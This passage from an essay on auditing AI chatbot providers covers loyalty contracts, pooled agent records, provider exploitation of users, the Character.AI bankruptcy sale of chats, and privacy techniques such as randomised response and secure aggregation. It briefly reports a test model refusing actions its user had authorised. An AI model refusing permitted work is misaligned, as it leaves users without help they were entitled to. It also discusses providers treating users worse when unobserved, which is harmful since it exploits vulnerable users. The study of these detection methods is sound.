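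One reply is that companies could promise loyalty in a contract. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, a report for the Stanford project, Greenwood (2026) reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none included a duty of loyalty. He suggests that companies building agents on such models accept specific duties instead, such as disclosing any payment from a seller that influences a recommendation.

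Greenwood also tested whether a model would keep such promises. He gave GPT-4o mini a contract that set out its duties, and another model judged that it behaved properly in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios. But only two of the 40 were good tests of whether a seller's payment influenced it, and it passed both. In some of its failures, it refused things the user had authorised, and an agent that cautious might also hesitate to report a provider. A more direct test would plant faults in a provider's answers, then compare how often the provider's own agent and other agents report them.

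Another reply is to use agents from independent organisations. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* suggests that non-profit agents could stand out by putting users' interests first. Consumer Reports also plans a neutral rating service for agents as part of its project with Stanford. But an independent agent may still run on a large company's model, which would let that company see the agent's monitoring requests. A small open model on the user's own device could do the recording and comparing instead.

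Competition may also help, because Google and OpenAI each have a good reason to let their agents report faults in each other's assistants. Either company might exaggerate, so whoever runs the pool would have to check their reports as carefully as anyone else's.

### Free-riding and terms of service

A user whose agent consults the pool without contributing gets the same scores as everyone else. If too many users do this, the pool runs out of records. This is less of a problem than with written reviews, because an agent can contribute automatically. The pool could also show its scores only to contributors, much as the law merchant heard complaints only from traders who had first asked about their partner. Planned comparisons cost money, but if 250 members split a one-dollar audit, each pays less than half a cent.

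Providers might respond by forbidding monitoring in their terms of service. A US case about shopping agents shows how far the law protects users here. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose assistant shopped in customers' Amazon accounts at their request. Amazon claimed this broke its terms and a federal law against unauthorised computer access. A lower court granted an injunction in March 2026, but a federal appeals court overturned it in August, as Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports. The appeals court reasoned that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

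The decision makes it harder to treat a user's agent as an intruder under that law. But it covers only the facts before the court and leaves open whether companies could be liable on other grounds, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity*. A provider could still ban automated testing in its terms and close the accounts of people who break them. A ban on agents that only save their users' own conversations would be harder to enforce, because these agents send no extra requests.

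### When only some users have agents

Gal and Elkin-Koren expect agents to help even people who don't use them. Agents can read the contract terms that most people skip, which gives suppliers a reason to write fairer terms. Customers without agents may then get those terms too. This works only if the supplier treats customers with and without agents alike. A chatbot provider that can tell who has an agent could treat those users well and exploit the rest.

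Suppose a provider that earns 100 a month could exploit 2% of its users for an extra profit of 2. Half of these users are fairly attentive, and exploiting them carries a 0.2% chance of exposure each month. For the other half, the chance is 0.05%. A scandal would cost the provider a tenth of its future profit (λ = 0.1), and δ is 0.99, so exposure costs it 990. By the pay-off condition, exploitation pays if

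G > q × 990.

At first the provider can't tell the two halves apart. Then the attentive users get agents, and the chance of exposure from exploiting them rises to 20% a month.

| | Extra profit a month | Chance of exposure | Expected loss | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody has an agent, and the provider exploits both halves** | 2 | 0.25% | 2.5 | No |
| **Half have agents, and the provider can't tell who** | 2 | 20% | 198 | No |
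| **Half have agents, and the provider exploits only the others** | 1 | 0.05% | 0.5 | Yes |

As with users outside a pool, if the provider can recognise agents, it can separate the two halves, and the less attentive users end up worse off than before. A scandal might also cost the provider less than 990, because users with agents would know that it had never exploited people like them.

If the provider can't recognise agents, all users are safe. Even if it can, a few mistakes are enough to deter it. If the chance of exposure rises in proportion to the share of exploited accounts that have agents the provider failed to notice, exploitation stops being worthwhile once that share reaches about one in 400.

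However, this assumes that each recorded case can expose the provider on its own, as with a refund that never came. If exploitation shows up only when groups are compared, a few records aren't enough. If the provider exploits 100,000 accounts and one in 400 has a hidden agent, the pool has records from 250 of them. At ten conversations a month each, the pool gains 2,500 a month, fewer than the 3,800 needed in the earlier example. The pool's records also don't show which members the provider has mistaken for users without agents.

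So it matters a great deal whether agents have to identify themselves. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Websites have legitimate reasons to want such labels, such as keeping out fraudulent traffic. But requiring every agent to carry one would also show a dishonest provider which users it could safely exploit.

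A pool could test whether a provider uses the labels this way. It would randomly choose half of its agents to identify themselves and leave the rest unlabelled. The users in both halves would be similar, so consistently worse answers for the unlabelled half would be strong evidence that the provider treats people differently when it thinks nobody is checking. The test would fail if the provider recognised agents by their behaviour, such as how fast they type, because it would then treat both halves well. Agents that only read their user's chats avoid this problem because the user does the typing.

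Even so, the people most at risk may be the last to get agents. An article by Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets* (2023), argues that sellers' algorithms make things worse for poorly informed consumers and that this strengthens the case for well-designed disclosure rules. Gal and Elkin-Koren hope that agents will make consumers more equal by helping people who are afraid of the internet or don't know how to find a good deal online. That could happen if agents came free with every phone and recorded by default. But if people have to seek them out and pay for them, the users who are already hardest to exploit will probably get them first.

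## What pooled chat records cost users in privacy

An investigator checking whether a chatbot treats lonely people worse than others has to know which users are lonely, and so does a provider that wants to exploit them. In the earlier example of a talkative and a quiet group, exploiting the quiet users wasn't worthwhile because one in twenty users classed as quiet actually belonged to the talkative group. If better data cuts such mistakes to one in a hundred, the monthly risk of exposure falls to about 0.07%, below the 0.1% threshold, and exploitation becomes worthwhile again. Records that protect users while an honest organisation holds them could therefore harm those users if a dishonest one obtained them.

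### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Under Chapter 11, a US company keeps running while a court supervises how it pays its debts or sells its assets. CNA reports that Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's technology and, according to the company's lawyer, wasn't interested in the sensitive user data. But Character Technologies also wanted to sell the chatbot business, including the chats.

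The Oregon Attorney General's *AG on AI selling user conversations* (2026) reports that the data for sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders, and some had confided in characters that posed as therapists. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, along with a risk score if the company had flagged the user. Whoever owns the data could use those scores to direct people to help, or to find people who are easy to pressure.

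Character.AI users had received mixed messages about whether the company could sell their data. Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the privacy policy allowed the company to disclose data when it sold assets, while a notice on its website said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The chatbot had apparently promised users that whatever they shared with it would stay private between them and the chatbot. According to a Justice Department filing described in Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026), the company had last updated the policy on July 1, when it was already looking for a buyer.

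The US Trustee's office, which oversees bankruptcy cases, filed a request for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser to the court on how a sale would affect customers' privacy. *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that the judge approved an appointment on November 17. He chose the narrower role that Character.AI had proposed over the broader one that state attorneys general wanted.

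The first bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale on November 23. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), they argued that the buyer wouldn't have to follow the old privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the chats without telling users. At a minimum, they wanted the sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

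Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026) reports that the contract excludes data the company had a legal duty to delete before the sale. The contract also states that users' existing consents let the buyer keep using the rest for the same purposes as before. But the seller makes that statement to the buyer, so users may not be able to enforce it. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that the old policy would bind a new owner, but the owner could offer users incentives to accept a different one.

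Smirks and Pangs, backed by the venture fund Octave, won the auction in December. It bid $24.7 million in cash, or about $32 million including other terms, according to CNA. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that no accounts or data of users under 18 will transfer. It also says it is not selling user data to a data buyer, because Smirks and Pangs will keep the platform running and users will keep their characters and chat histories.

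Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands. But it misses children registered as adults, and adults' chats about suicide or illness would still transfer.

An operator is also easier to deter than a data broker, because an operator that abuses the chats can lose the users it has just paid for. A broker has no such users, so its reputational loss λ is close to zero, and its victims may never have heard of it. The states' worry about resale is therefore serious, since an operator could later sell the chats to a broker.

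The court scheduled a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8. Geoghegan (2026) reports in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* that the attorneys general and the ombudsman asked on December 3 for a seven-day delay. The judge had not yet approved either sale.

If a bankrupt AI provider sold the chats of nearly all its adult users, the sale could make selective exploitation easier for the next owner, although it wouldn't itself be an example of it. Those chats would come from the provider's own log, but an outside pool would hold similar records, and the organisation that runs it could go bankrupt too.

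### Should anyone else see the chats?

Someone who wants to keep chats between the user and the provider might argue as follows:

1. People tell chatbots things that they tell hardly anyone else.
2. Removing names from these conversations doesn't make them anonymous.
3. Every extra copy is one more that someone can steal, sell or obtain through a court.
4. People who know this will be less open and will get worse help as a result.
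5. Catching providers that exploit some of their users isn't worth these costs.

The Character.AI chats are strong evidence that people confide in chatbots. Saubestre says that detailed chats over several months can identify a person even without a name. This is a strong reason not to share whole transcripts, but a much weaker reason not to share a record containing only "Welsh speaker, bad answer".

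Extra copies of chat records add risk, and bankruptcy makes promises about them less reliable. In EPIC's *AI Weekly*, Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the privacy group, compares bankruptcy to a free pass out of a company's privacy obligations. That may be too pessimistic, since Character.AI agreed to leave out minors' accounts after the states objected. The provider also has its own copy whether or not anyone builds a pool. A pool of a few thousand volunteers' transcripts is a real risk for those volunteers but adds little risk for everyone else.

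Whether people become less open depends on what they know. Character.AI's users confided in it under a policy that allowed disclosure in a sale, but most had probably never read the policy. News about such cases could make people more careful. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about privacy. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. An auditor who reads 3,000 random conversations a month reads far fewer, but she is also a stranger, and users should at least know about her.

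The main disagreement is over whether catching exploitation is worth the loss of privacy. When only the user and the provider can see a chat, nobody else can check whether the provider is misusing it for profit. A provider can sincerely defend its users' privacy and still benefit from the secrecy. Lonely or indebted users have the most sensitive chats, but keeping those chats private doesn't clearly serve them if it lets the provider mistreat them.

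Those people might reasonably prefer either risk, which is a good reason to ask them. But asking for consent would shrink the pool by many records. When the bookseller Borders went bankrupt, an ombudsman recommended that Barnes & Noble get customers' consent before taking over their data. Barnes & Noble replied that this "would destroy the value of the transaction", according to Crowell & Moring. The quiet users whose records are most needed may also be the least likely to agree.

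### A legal privilege for AI conversations

In 2025 Sam Altman suggested that conversations with an AI should have legal protection similar to that of conversations with a lawyer or a doctor. Attorney-client privilege, for example, lets a client keep what she told her lawyer out of court, even if it is relevant to the case. A fair argument for extending such protection to AI is that people now ask chatbots many of the questions they would ask a professional, and those who can't afford a professional may have no protected alternative.

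Whether the privilege would also shield the provider depends on who holds it. Attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, so a lawyer can't use it to hide her own malpractice from a client who sues her. If an AI privilege worked the same way, a user could still show a court her own chats, and a dead user's family could do so if the law let them act on the user's behalf. But if the provider could claim the privilege against a user's wishes, it could withhold the log of how it treated her.

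Even a privilege that belongs to users would make it harder to prove that a provider treats one group worse, because the proof requires other people's chats. A plaintiff couldn't ask millions of strangers to waive their privilege. The law could make an exception for a neutral expert who compares the chats and reports only totals to the court.

The privilege wouldn't have stopped the Character.AI sale either, since it only limits what courts can demand. Preventing such sales would require a duty of confidentiality that binds the provider and any later owner. Lawyers and doctors have a duty like this as well as the privilege.

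### Flipping answers at random

Much of the conflict disappears if nobody has to read the chats. An investigator comparing groups mostly needs to know how often things go wrong in each, and she can estimate that without learning any one person's answer for certain. Randomised response, which survey researchers have used for embarrassing questions since the 1960s, adds deliberate errors to the answers. For example, each user's device could classify a conversation as having gone badly or not, then flip that "yes" or "no" with probability one quarter before sending it.

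If a share p of conversations go badly, the share of "yes" answers is

¾p + ¼(1 − p) = ¼ + p/2.

A rise in bad outcomes from 2% to 3% therefore raises the share of "yes" answers only from 26% to 26.5%. The difference is half as large as before, and the random flips add noise. The sample-size formula now gives 7.85 × 0.387 ÷ 0.000025, or a little over 121,000 conversations from each group, compared with 3,800 without flipping.

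Flipping fewer answers would make detection easier but protect users less. The last column of the table gives the chance that a "yes" is true when it comes from a user with the ordinary 2% rate.

| Chance of flipping | Conversations needed from each group | Chance that a "yes" is true |
|---|---|---|
| **No flipping** | 3,800 | 100% |
| **1 in 20** | 13,000 | 28% |
| **1 in 10** | 26,000 | 16% |
| **1 in 4** | 121,000 | 6% |

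A large group can supply 121,000 conversations fairly easily. If each member has ten conversations a month, about 12,000 members would produce that many in one month. A group of 500 would need about two years, and the provider might have changed its model several times by then.

The protection also weakens each time a device reports the same fact. Suppose it reports every day whether its user is lonely, and randomizes each report separately. After a month, about three quarters of a lonely user's reports will be "yes", compared with one quarter of other people's, so lonely users are easy to identify from the pooled data. To prevent this, the device has to randomize the answer once and keep sending the same result.

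These figures assume that the pooled records correctly show which group each user belongs to, but for lonely users, group membership may be the most sensitive fact of all. Suppose the group makes up 1% of users and the devices flip the group label instead of the outcome. Only about 3% of the conversations that carry the label then come from the group. To detect the same rise from 2% to 3%, the investigator needs about 12 million conversations drawn at random, compared with 230,000 when the labels are accurate. If the devices flip both the label and the outcome, she needs about 470 million.

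### Totals, trusted readers and private logs

Other methods keep the records accurate but limit who sees them. With secure aggregation, devices disguise their answers so that the pool's operator can read only the total. A trusted intermediary is an independent organisation that reads the chats and publishes only its findings. User-held logs stay on each user's device unless she chooses to share them.

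| | What it reveals | To whom | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secure aggregation** | Totals for each group | Whoever runs the pool | Differences between groups that someone thought to compare |
| **Trusted intermediary** | Whole conversations | The intermediary, and anyone who gets hold of its copy | Almost any pattern, including ones nobody suspected |
| **User-held logs** | Nothing until the user shows her log | Whoever she shows it to | Cases that one log can prove, such as a refund that never came |

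In secure aggregation, each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. For example, Ana and Carla have had no bad answers and Ben has had one. Ana and Ben share the number 40, Ana and Carla share 15, and Ben and Carla share 62. Ana's device sends 0 + 40 + 15 = 55, Ben's sends 1 − 40 + 62 = 23, and Carla's sends 0 − 15 − 62 = −77. When the pool adds the three messages, the secret numbers cancel out, and the total shows one bad answer but not who received it. Real systems use much larger random numbers, so that a single message reveals nothing about its sender's count.

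Because the total is exact, the investigator again needs only 3,800 conversations from each group. But if Welsh speakers get more bad answers, she can't read a few of their chats to see whether they asked harder questions. She has to think of that explanation herself and send the devices another question to test it. Cryptographic checks can ensure that each device sends a 0 or a 1, but not that the answer is true, and false reports are harder to spot when nobody can examine them individually. Totals can also expose a person's answer. If one person joins a group between two counts and nothing else changes, the difference between the totals reveals what she answered.

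An intermediary can read the chats and follow up on whatever looks odd, but users then depend on its honesty, security and finances. It could reduce these risks by deleting each transcript as soon as it has scored it, and by holding any data it keeps in a legal trust that its creditors can't touch. A legal privilege that stopped litigants from demanding the intermediary's copies might also do more good than a privilege for AI conversations in general. Litigants could still demand the originals from the provider, so the privilege wouldn't help the provider hide anything.

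User-held logs need no central store. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Character.AI reminded users during the bankruptcy that they could export their data or delete their accounts. A user who did both would keep her evidence, and her chats would stay out of the sale if the company deleted its copy in time. But the exported file would need the provider's digital signature to count as proof. If many users deleted their accounts, auditors would have little to sample, which would hurt people who never look at their own logs.

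User-held logs and secure aggregation work well together. An investigator could send a question to everyone's device, and each device could search its own log and return a disguised answer. If one group's total looked bad, she could ask some of its members for permission to read particular conversations. Most users would never have to show anyone a transcript.

If the pool had a minimum group size, as Clio does, exploitation of very small groups would still go undetected. To discover it, someone would have to read those users' chats, or one of the users would have to notice the problem and come forward.
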